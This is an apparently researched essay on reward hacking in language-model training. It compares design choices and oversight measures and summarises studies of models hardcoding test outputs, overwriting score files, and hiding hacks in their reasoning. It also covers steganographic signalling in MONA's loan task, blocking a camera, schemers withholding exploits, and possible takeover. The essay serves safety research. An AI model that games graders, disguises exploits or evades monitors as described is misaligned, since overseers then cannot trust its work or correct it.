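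The ladder bonus was part of a reward function learned from human feedback. People who compare two short clips tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position. The usual learning method treats their choices as judgments of only the rewards within each clip, so it assigns reward to reaching a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward can then equal the value function plus a constant. Their proof assumes unlimited data, with each comparison made between single steps from the same situation and the comparisons together linking every situation. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of the reward and the value function.

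The theorem about severe failure covers only the three-situation example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of the mistake is probably too strict for real settings. They expect trouble where the most rewarding situations are hard to revisit and an unrewarding stepping stone is easy to revisit. The dog can lift its paws all day, so the trainer's treat for lifting them looks risky by this standard. She avoids the problem by stopping the treats once the dog lifts its paws reliably, but an automated grader with a fixed bonus would keep giving it. Turner's example therefore supports intermediate rewards that someone withdraws in time.

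Designers who can state the end exactly may not need to reward the means. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess. A reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for everything else captures what the player wants, and keeping the queen matters only if it helps to win.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that can't change which policy is best. The designers choose a *potential* Φ(s), any number they like for each situation s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

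F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on future rewards. Over a whole episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount.

Suppose the coding model can edit its program and rerun the ten tests for the median task any number of times, and the designers give a reward of 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass. A model that breaks and repairs the same test 20 times gets a total reward of 2, twice the reward for a finished program. If the designers instead use a potential of 0.1 per passing test with no discounting, breaking a test subtracts 0.1 and repairing it adds 0.1, so the loop yields no net reward. Under the same potential, a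 model that hardcodes three answers and stops gets 0.3 along the way and loses it at the end.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless designers know more about the task, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best (apart from rescaling the rewards or shifting them by a constant). Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the bonuses no longer cancel if the potential at the end of the episode depends on what the agent did.

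On the target view, this guarantee is valuable because the bonus gives a reward-maximising policy no new incentive to delay. But it doesn't make the original reward more accurate, so if overwriting the score file earned the most reward before the bonus was added, it still does afterwards.

Designers can conclude much less from the guarantee about what a policy learns before it reaches the optimum. The guarantee holds for every potential, including one that rewards the model for breaking tests, but *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the speed of learning depends on the potential. Real runs may also stop well short of the best policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), a study of a simulated running robot, notes that practical choices such as the network and exploration method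 can keep an agent from reaching the best policy in a reasonable time.

Q-learning keeps a table of estimated future reward for each action in each situation. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that adding the bonus has the same effect on the agent's choices as starting that table with the potentials filled in. The bonus thus works like a first guess about which situations are promising, and a bad guess can mislead the agent for a long time. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that this equivalence holds for neural networks.

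For the coding model, such a bonus might have no effect. All attempts at one problem start from the same situation, so the bonuses add the same constant to every score, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. Other policy-gradient methods credit individual steps, but the bonus doesn't change their average update either. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any bonus that changes what these methods learn on average, as the trainer's treat is meant to.

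A compromise is to use an unprotected bonus and fade it out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm by Behboudian and colleagues that shrinks the added rewards during training until only the original reward remains. This should work for a policy that pursues reward, provided it detects the change. If reward only shapes the policy, the habits that the bonus taught may outlast the bonus. The dog's trainer wants this, but it is a problem if the bonus also taught the policy to break tests.

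### When in training accuracy matters most

Turner expects accurate rewards to matter most in early and middle training. He concludes that it probably doesn't matter how designers score an extremely capable AI's plan for a high-tech factory. Such an AI could secretly set its own learning rate to zero to avoid being changed, or choose the reward itself if it wanted to change. He adds that supervision is easier at earlier stages, though still hard.

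This advice assumes that the system will eventually control its own updates and that the values it learns early will last. Turner says that the argument suggests the conclusion but doesn't prove it. In *Steering RL Training*, the model usually found the exploit within 80 to 100 steps, which supports paying attention to the early stages. If the rewards had become accurate only near the end, the habit would already have formed.

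In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Alex Mallen instead recommends improving the reward especially towards the end of training, in safety-critical areas such as research on AI safety. He worries about policies that do good work only where someone might check it. Safety research is hard to check, so such a policy could produce work that is convincing but wrong. But if the policy already aims for a high score, it only has to learn what now earns one, and it can work out how to do that. A small amount of accurate training might therefore redirect it quickly.

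Developers might not need extra training if the policy believes what its prompt says about the reward. Redwood Research therefore recommends that developers describe rewards honestly, at least in one trusted part of the prompt. A policy that learns from its interactions after release would probably discover a lie and stop believing such descriptions. The experiments with invented documents somewhat support the idea of quick redirection, because the late o3 checkpoint mostly kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed about its grader.

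Mallen's advice assumes that the policy already pursues reward or something like it, that it can't yet control how training updates it, and that it will keep acting as though the late criteria apply. The last assumption is the weakest. Redwood Research acknowledges that it is unclear what a reward-seeker would do if it had strong evidence that nobody was scoring it. This late training is meant only to make the policy's work more useful, not to improve its motives.

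Current systems seem to fall between these cases. Later alignment training greatly reduced o3's misaligned actions in the test with falsified logs, so late rewards could still change its behaviour, though possibly without changing what it was pursuing. A designer who can't tell which kind of policy is in training has reason to work on making rewards accurate both early and late in the run. If the policy doesn't pursue reward, a short period of accurate scoring at the end may not undo its habits.

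### What to do about a known exploit

Suppose the designers discover that the coding model copies expected outputs in 99 per cent of its attempts and writes an honest program in the rest. They correct the reward so that copying earns 0 and an honest program earns 1. A reward-seeker that learns of the correction will stop copying at once. A policy that copies out of habit can unlearn the habit only as fast as it samples honest programs. With exact softmax updates and a learning rate of 1, it needs more than 50 updates before half its programs are honest. If it had started with one honest program in 10,000, it would need about 5,000 updates.

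Some corrections stop rewarding the habit but don't discourage it. When a model replaces the function that checks its program, the designers can make the grader ignore the replacement and run its own tests. Replacing the function then no longer raises the score, but it doesn't lower the score of a correct program either. As long as programs with the replacement are correct as often as those without it, training on average won't discourage the replacement. The model will keep replacing the function and will benefit wherever another grader still has the flaw. To remove the habit, designers have to penalise the attempt itself, as in the runs where penalties kept hacking near zero.

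Penalties may work less well on a policy that pursues reward. Redwood Research expects training against visible misbehaviour to leave the underlying motive in place and produce subtler misbehaviour. Repeating this many times may select for policies, including schemers, that exploit errors in training but take care to look well behaved under inspection. This is a prediction about future systems, and Redwood Research calls its whole analysis speculative. Still, designers have a reason not to treat the disappearance of a known exploit as proof that the policy has stopped looking for others.

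Removing the environment stops new rewards for the exploit, but it also removes the opportunity to correct the habit, so the model may copy just as often the next time it finds a readable test file. In the toy model of reward-seeking, removal helps by reducing the number of environments where reasoning about the grader increases reward, but only if designers do it before that reasoning has become common.

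Retraining from an earlier checkpoint is the most thorough remedy on the shaping view, because it discards the updates that the faulty reward produced. The designers need a checkpoint from before the habit spread. The model in *Steering RL Training* hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of attempts before training, so 1,000 attempts by a clean checkpoint should contain about one such case. Nine or ten would suggest that the habit had already begun. The designers also have to correct the reward before they restart, or the model will probably learn to exploit the flaw again. If the exploit came from a few hacked examples in earlier fine-tuning, as in *Countdown-Code*, they need a checkpoint from before that fine-tuning.

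Returning to an earlier checkpoint can also remove a motive that arose after it. But a developer who keeps restarting until the tests detect no hacking could end up selecting a policy that hides its exploits.

The remaining option, inoculation prompting, leaves the reward as it is and changes the training prompt to permit the exploit. It has had mixed results against hacking in reinforcement learning. Redwood Research suggests adding a smaller amount of training without the permission, on the tasks whose grading developers trust most, so that good behaviour under ordinary prompts doesn't depend entirely on generalisation. Redwood also worries that the method might replace reward-seeking with scheming. The policy would learn throughout training that developers want it to protect its values while it exploits the reward, which is close to how a schemer reasons.

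Mallen and Anders Woodruff have proposed going further by deliberately giving the policy a mild form of reward-seeking, which they call a *spillway motivation*. Before reinforcement learning, developers would train the model on documents that describe this motive, hoping that rewarded exploits would strengthen it rather than a worse one. After release, they would satisfy the motive by simply granting a high score. Redwood Research acknowledges the risk that the documents lead the model to try more exploits. On the shaping view, the proposal seems to do more harm than good, because it strengthens a motive that training might never have produced.

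### KL penalties

A KL penalty changes which policy is best. If the weight on the penalty is λ, the policy that maximises average reward minus the penalty gives each output x a probability proportional to

Q(x) e^(G(x)/λ),

where Q(x) is the starting model's probability and G(x) is the given reward. The table shows how often the best policy overwrites the score file in the earlier three-option example, where doing so earns 10 but starts with a probability of one in a million.

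| Weight on the penalty (λ) | Reward as given | Reward capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1.2% | about 1 in a million |
| 0.5 | 99% | about 2 in a million |

Lowering the penalty weight from 1 to 0.5 makes a rare exploit nearly universal. Designers can't calculate a safe weight without knowing how much reward the exploit earns and how rarely the starting model would try it. If they knew both, they could probably fix the error instead. When errors are heavy-tailed, a penalty may fail at any weight.

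On the shaping view, the penalty is useful mainly because it keeps the policy close to episodes the designers have some experience of. But it preserves the starting model's bad habits along with its good ones. If the designers fix the reward but measure divergence from the model that learned to copy, the penalty will discourage the policy from unlearning the copying, so they should measure divergence from a model without that habit.

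For a policy that pursues reward, the penalty for diverging from the starting model is another deduction from the score. It applies only during training and measures divergence only on training prompts. A policy could stay close to the starting model on all of those prompts and still behave very differently when it finds a readable test file after release.

### Early stopping and capped rewards

Early stopping limits how much the policy can learn from errors in the reward. A shorter run samples fewer rare exploits. The measurements by Gao and colleagues suggest stopping near when the independent judge's score peaks. The given reward keeps rising past that point, so to find it designers need a second measure that training doesn't optimise.

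Recent evidence provides a separate reason to stop training early under the target view. In the 2026 experiments on o3, the model's beliefs about the grader influenced its behavior much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one. Stopping sooner would have produced a model that followed its grader less, and probably a less capable one. But this was a single run, and nobody has shown that stopping at a particular point prevents the motive to satisfy the grader. Ending training also doesn't stop a policy that already looks for flaws from using them.

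Capping the reward limits how much a model can learn from one chance exploit. In the three-option example, with a learning rate of 1, overwriting the score file once early in training was enough to make it the most likely choice. With the reward capped at 1, the same overwrite raises the probability of that choice only from 1 in a million to about 4.5 in a million.

Under GRPO, a cap also protects the correct programs. Suppose a group of eight attempts has four correct programs that earn 1, three broken ones that earn 0, and one attempt that overwrites a file and earns 10. The average is 1.75, so the correct programs are below average and the update makes them less likely. With a cap at 1, the average is about 0.63 and the update makes them more likely. The overwritten file still counts as a full success, though, so the update reinforces the exploit as much as a correct program. If every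 other attempt in the group earns 0, the cap makes no difference, because GRPO's scaling gives a lone reward of 1 the same weight as a lone reward of 10.

When reward is capped, a reward-seeker can't gain more by exploiting an error in the reward function, however large, than by succeeding honestly and earning the maximum. But it still has a reason to prefer whichever method is more certain to earn that maximum. Redwood Research makes the same point about very capable systems. Even a system that wants something people could easily provide might take it by force, if that were more reliable than trusting them to provide it.

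### The recommendations compared

| Design choice | If reward only shapes the policy | If the policy pursues reward | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate rewards | Use them to teach, then withdraw them | Reward the end, or use bonuses that cancel | Pay no bonus that the policy can collect again and again |
| Timing of accuracy | Early and middle training | Late training, in safety-critical areas | Little, so an unsure designer needs both |
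| Known exploit | Penalise it, or restart from before the habit | Correct the reward, and expect a search for other flaws | Correct the error before training further |
| KL penalty | Keep the policy near familiar episodes | Don't rely on it after release | Measure divergence from a model without the exploit |
| Early stopping | Stop before rare exploits turn up | Stop before the motive spreads | Use a second measure to decide when |
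| Capped reward | Limit the effect of one exploit | Remove the appeal of enormous errors | Set the cap at the reward for full success |

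## What each account advises for oversight

Overseers can check only a small part of what a policy does. The shaping view favours reading training episodes and studying what the policy learned from them, since only those episodes entered the updates. The target view favours trying to find exploits before the policy finds them. It also gives overseers a reason to keep evaluators reliable after release, when the policy may still act on what it expects them to reward.

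### What a random sample can find

If an exploit occurs in a share p of episodes, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen episodes contains it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for 500 episodes from a run of a million.

| Share of episodes with the exploit | Chance that 500 episodes include it | Expected occurrences in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 39% | 1,000 |
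| 0.01% | 5% | 100 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Overseers will probably miss the exploit in the third row, yet about 100 episodes containing it will be used in training updates, and each may receive the maximum reward. They would have to read about 30,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If they read 500 episodes and find no exploit, they can be 95 per cent confident only that an exploit occurs in less than about 0.6 per cent of episodes, which could still be almost 6,000 in the run. These figures assume that readers recognise every exploit they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding the exploit in the top row falls to 92 per cent.

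Overseers can find exploits more easily by reading the episodes that update the policy most strongly. On a problem that the policy rarely solves, the few attempts that pass produce the largest updates under GRPO. Suppose 2 per cent of attempts pass, and one attempt in 10,000 passes through an exploit. The exploit then accounts for one pass in 200, so an overseer who reads 500 passing attempts has a 92 per cent chance of seeing it. On a problem that the policy passes half the time, the chance is only about 10 per cent.

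Spreading the reading over the run also helps if the exploit is becoming more common. Suppose it appears in 0.01 per cent of episodes at the first checkpoint and doubles by each checkpoint after that. Overseers who read 50 episodes at each of the first ten checkpoints will find it more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if they read all 500 at the first. About half the time, though, they won't find it until it has passed 1 per cent.

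Reading training episodes shows what training rewarded, but overseers also need to find out how far the model generalised what it learned. The earlier experiments suggest changing whatever stayed the same in training, such as the name of the checking function, and including cues from the training prompts in later tests. They also suggest reading the model's reasoning in episodes that ended in honest programs.

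### Searching for exploits before the policy does

Reading training episodes can't reveal an exploit that appears in none of them. To find the hardcoding exploit before the test file becomes readable, someone has to make the file readable in a trial and try to get full marks without computing a median. This may take little effort, since a flaw that training never reached can still be easy to find.

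Fixing only some of a grader's exploits helps much less if the policy is also searching for them. Suppose a grader has 50 exploits, all equally common in training, and the overseers find and fix 40. On the shaping view, this removes about 80 per cent of the exploited episodes. But if a reward-seeker has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each of the remaining ten, it finds at least one 99.9 per cent of the time.

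This calculation assumes that the ten flaws the overseers missed are no harder to find than the rest. If the overseers and the policy search in similar ways, the policy will probably miss those ten too. Overseers therefore have a reason to search with a model at least as capable as the policy, perhaps a copy of it.

A reward-seeking copy of a model might be good at searching for exploits. Redwood Research points out that when developers train a model with separate rewards for finding mistakes in its own work or confessing to reward hacking, the review counts as a new episode. A policy that cares only about reward in the current episode then has no reason to hide what it did in the earlier one. But a schemer might withhold the best exploits, and so might a policy that wants to stay in use and expects developers to discard it if they learn too much.

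The two accounts differ on the purpose of evaluators after release. If reward is only a shaping signal, switching off the grader has no effect on the model's habits once updates have stopped. A model that has reward as its target may behave as though it were still in training, because it can't rule that out, so its behaviour depends on what it thinks someone might check.

Occasional audits may not deter a policy that maximises expected reward. Suppose overseers audit 1 per cent of episodes and recognise half the exploits they see, and so catch one exploit in 200. If honest work on a task would earn nothing and an undetected exploit earns 1, the policy will still use the exploit unless the penalty for being caught exceeds 199. Doubling the share of exploits recognised would help as much as doubling the share of episodes audited, because the chance of catching an exploit is the product of the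 two rates.

Overseers can also test directly whether a model wants reward. In what Redwood Research calls an *honest test*, developers give the model real control over its weights and training in an isolated copy, and see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. A model that wants only current reward should do so even though this reveals its motive. The test fails if the model doesn't believe the offer, and developers who train against the result may just teach it not to believe such offers.

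### Whether to penalise detected misbehaviour

Penalising an exploit can remove it or make it harder to detect. Suppose honest work succeeds half the time and exploits always pass. A detector flags 90 per cent of open exploits but only 10 per cent of disguised ones, and a flagged episode gets a reward of −1.

| Behaviour | Share at the start | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with it |
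|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open exploit | 9.9% | 1 | −0.8 |
| Disguised exploit | 0.1% | 1 | 0.8 |

If each update multiplies a behaviour's probability by the exponential of its average reward, as in the earlier example, then without the penalty the open exploit overtakes honest work after 5 updates. With the penalty, the open exploit dies out, but the disguised one overtakes honest work after 23. The penalty would have worked if the detector had caught more than a quarter of the disguised exploits. The detection rate is hard to measure because overseers seldom see disguised exploits.

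On the shaping view, penalizing the exploits that a detector catches can fail even if the policy doesn't intend to disguise them. Some exploits happen to take a form that the detector misses, and the updates strengthen those. The penalty works if training never samples such a form and no other update makes one more likely. On the target view, the policy can work out what the detector looks for and adopt a disguise it has never tried before.

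*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case that either process could produce. An agent trained to make money starts sending phishing emails with ransomware, and a program that scans outgoing code catches it. If developers then train the agent against the scanner, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it.

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). It reports that in their written reasoning, models often state openly that they plan to misbehave, even writing "Let's hack", and that a second model can flag these plans. When OpenAI penalised such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent.

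According to *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, training in the experiment kept rewarding the hacks while punishing explicit reasoning about them. The same hacked program therefore earned more reward if the model didn't mention the hack, which is enough to explain why the model concealed its hacks. This is strong evidence against penalising the reasoning while leaving the reward error in place, but much weaker evidence against penalising the hack itself, which worked in *Steering RL Training* when the true tests identified the hacks.

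Later research makes deliberate concealment a less likely explanation for the 2025 result. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities that asked 13 reasoning models to change how they reasoned while solving a problem, for instance by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in 0.1 to about 15.4 per cent of cases. A model that can rarely change its reasoning on request probably can't do so reliably to fool a detector, but training updates can still favour uninformative reasoning. The newest models in the study included GPT-5.2, so the result may not hold for more capable ones.

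Developers can also teach a model rules instead of only penalising violations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to the task, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained. The models may also have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests, and a reward-seeker that recognised a test would show the same fall.

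### Keeping a signal out of the reward

A signal that training doesn't optimise remains useful as evidence because the policy has been under no pressure to satisfy it. For this reason, OpenAI advised developers in 2025 not to put strong optimisation pressure on a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI repeated the advice in training guidelines published on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning. They also recommend adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and checking training data by hand and with AI agents.

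If the grader is given only the submitted program and the commands the model ran, a hack gets the same penalty whether or not the model reasoned about it openly, so the reward doesn't directly encourage the model to hide its reasoning. This protection is incomplete because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer. A model that learns to make its answers look innocent may start to write more innocent-looking reasoning too.

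Keeping the two apart is also difficult in practice. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders could see the reasoning of recent OpenAI models during some of their training. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the company measures during training how reliably a model's reasoning and actions reveal mistakes or unsafe behaviour.

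Overseers can also keep other signals out of the reward, such as a set of expert reviews or a group of hidden tests. The drawback is that a good signal would also improve the reward. But overseers can make limited use of a signal and still rely on it afterward. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints by their hidden test scores passes on at most 3.3 bits of information about those tests, while giving a pass or fail on each of 100,000 training episodes can pass on up to 100,000 bits. Choosing a checkpoint therefore gives the policy far less opportunity to fit the tests, as long as developers don't restart and choose again many times.

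### Approving one step at a time

Some exploits look harmless until a later step produces a reward. Farquhar and colleagues define a *multi-step* reward hack as one that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), stops training from reinforcing the first step for rewards that later steps produce.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step t with its own reward and the discounted rewards that follow:

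r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

MONA credits it with

r_t + A_t,

where A_t is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The policy can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write tests for a programming problem and then write a program that passed them. An AI judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both earn 1 at the first step, but the model's programs pass 95 per cent of the easy tests and 50 per cent of the thorough ones. Ordinary training without discounting credits easy tests with 1.95 and thorough tests with 1.5. MONA credits both with 1, so it does not favour easy tests.

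With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them, so it scored well in training but badly on hidden tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training and higher on the hidden tests, although both methods used the same rewards. The model tried the exploit during training under both methods. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

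The second experiment shows how a policy can pass information to itself without an overseer noticing. The model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, then based its decisions on the tone. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

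A penalty for mentioning nationality seems to have had little to do with this. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the penalty's sign by mistake, so it rewarded those mentions, and the ordinary model still hid the information in the tone. They suggest the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment used a simple grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and get both into the hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so blocking the camera increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the agent trained with MONA did not. When the experimenters made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent had to look further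 ahead to do the task well, but with the right limit on how far it looked, it could still do so without learning to block the camera.

The overseer has to base approval on their own judgement of the plan, before anyone sees the outcome. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried scoring each summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The model quickly learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the exploit returned.

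MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the coding experiment, the model could still hardcode the expected outputs at the second step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than overseers can accurately evaluate. They expect the policy to perform worse as a result, because it won't learn good plans that no overseer understands. They give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. They thought this loss of performance wasn't justified for the systems of 2025, and advised developers to get better at detecting reward hacking first.

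On the shaping view, MONA removes one way that a reward error at a later step can strengthen an earlier one. Another remains because the steps share parameters, so learning an exploit at one step can still change what the policy does at others. On the target view, Redwood Research suggests that MONA might produce a policy that seeks credit only for its current action, which would make long schemes harder. But MONA might not correct a policy that already pursues reward over the whole episode. In the coding task, such a policy could write easy tests without losing any credit at the first step, so training would not correct it. It could also try to win approval by misleading the overseer.

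### Telling the policy what earns reward

Redwood Research recommends honest descriptions of the reward as a way to redirect a reward-seeker. These descriptions could also let developers score work by its results months later, which they can't easily do in training.

A policy that cares only about its current episode would ignore results that arrive after that episode, so Redwood suggests a chain of forecasts. Developers would score today's work by next week's forecast of its eventual value, score next week's forecast by the following week's, and continue until the result is known. This could make the policy more open to other people's promises of later reward, and gaming a long-term measure could do more damage. Redwood would therefore base only a minority of the incentives on such measures.

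Honesty can also backfire if the grader is weak. A reward-seeker that is accurately told the grader runs only ten visible tests learns exactly which failures the grader will miss. A policy with only a habit of copying expected outputs might not respond to the description, so on the shaping view overseers can't rely on the description to correct anything.

### Granting a policy what it wants

Alex Mallen goes further in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. If a policy seeks a high score, developers can give it one, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. Mallen compares this policy to a hungry dog, which obeys while the trainer controls the food but is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or it has found food elsewhere. Overseers can't closely check much of the safety research they want from AI systems, so a policy often does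 this work without close supervision.

To set the payment, developers would offer the policy a choice on real tasks. One option is a guaranteed payment plus a small bonus for good work, and the other is a 99 per cent chance of whichever easily provided outcome it most prefers. They would adjust the guaranteed payment until the policy was roughly indifferent between the two, then pay that amount after release. If the policy prefers an actual training update with full reward, they could run the update on a copy and never deploy that copy.

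In theory, a policy whose unintended wants all take few resources to satisfy will then cooperate as long as its chance of successfully taking control is below 0.99 times its confidence that developers will deliver what they promised. The threshold is 99 per cent if the policy is fully confident, but falls to about 59 per cent if it is only 60 per cent confident. The proposal therefore depends heavily on developers keeping their promises, including those made during experiments.

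Mallen raises several objections himself. The policy may also have ambitious goals that nothing developers offer would satisfy. If 90 per cent of its unwanted motivation is easy to satisfy and 10 per cent is ambitious, satisfying the first part leaves only the second to direct its behaviour, though the risk of losing what it was offered would still restrain it. A satisfied policy may give up on hard tasks, for example after a program has failed its tests ten times. More training might restore the effort, but might also make the policy harder to satisfy.

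The preferences are also hard to identify. When Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 a charity donation or a chance of something it wanted more, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. Overseers might also mistake serious misbehaviour for a harmless want, or lose natural examples of misbehaviour that would have warned others. Mallen doesn't expect the method to keep working for systems vastly more powerful than people.

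On the shaping view, a guaranteed score does little good. Mallen acknowledges that it can't remove a habit of hardcoding, and if developers gave every training episode the same reward, the average update would be zero. His proposal avoids this problem because it gives the guaranteed score after release and doesn't change the deployed model. An overseer could test the proposal on a small scale by comparing how often the model exploits hard-to-check tasks with and without the guarantee.

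### Dividing effort when the motive is unclear

An overseer who doesn't know which account is correct should start with measures that help under both. Searching the graders for flaws before training helps prevent a habit of exploiting them from forming and leaves a reward-seeker fewer flaws to find. Reading passing attempts on hard problems shows both what training is reinforcing and where the graders are weak. If the grader penalises exploits based on the program and its results, without seeing the reasoning, training avoids rewarding the model for leaving exploits out of its reasoning under either account. Keeping at least one good signal out of training lets the overseer check whether the penalties worked.

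Time spent on one of these measures still leaves less for the others, but each has diminishing returns. If an exploit occurs in 0.1 per cent of episodes, a reviewer who reads 500 episodes has a 39 per cent chance of finding it, and reading another 500 adds only 24 percentage points. A search for flaws will probably also find the easiest ones first. It is therefore better to divide the time among the measures than to use it all on those recommended by the account that seems slightly more likely.

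Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI for an assessment announced in November 2026. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and, separately, whether strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion can bring it out.

The value of other measures depends more on which account is right. MONA gives up some performance and makes most sense where later steps can exploit what earlier steps set up. Guaranteed payments help only if the policy seeks something that developers can grant, and they may make it less diligent. A detailed description of the grader can redirect a reward-seeker but also reveals the grader's flaws to it. Before using these measures, an overseer should test whether the policy's behaviour changes with its beliefs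 about the grader, as o3's did. If it does, the overseer should put more effort into finding flaws in the grader and keeping evaluators reliable after release.

Developers face the hardest choice when a signal kept out of training shows that the policy is still misbehaving. Redwood Research says they must then deploy a visibly flawed model, train against the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors. Training against the signal may fix the problem under either account, but afterwards the signal will no longer reliably show whether the problem is fixed. An overseer with several independent signals can train on one and check the result with the others.
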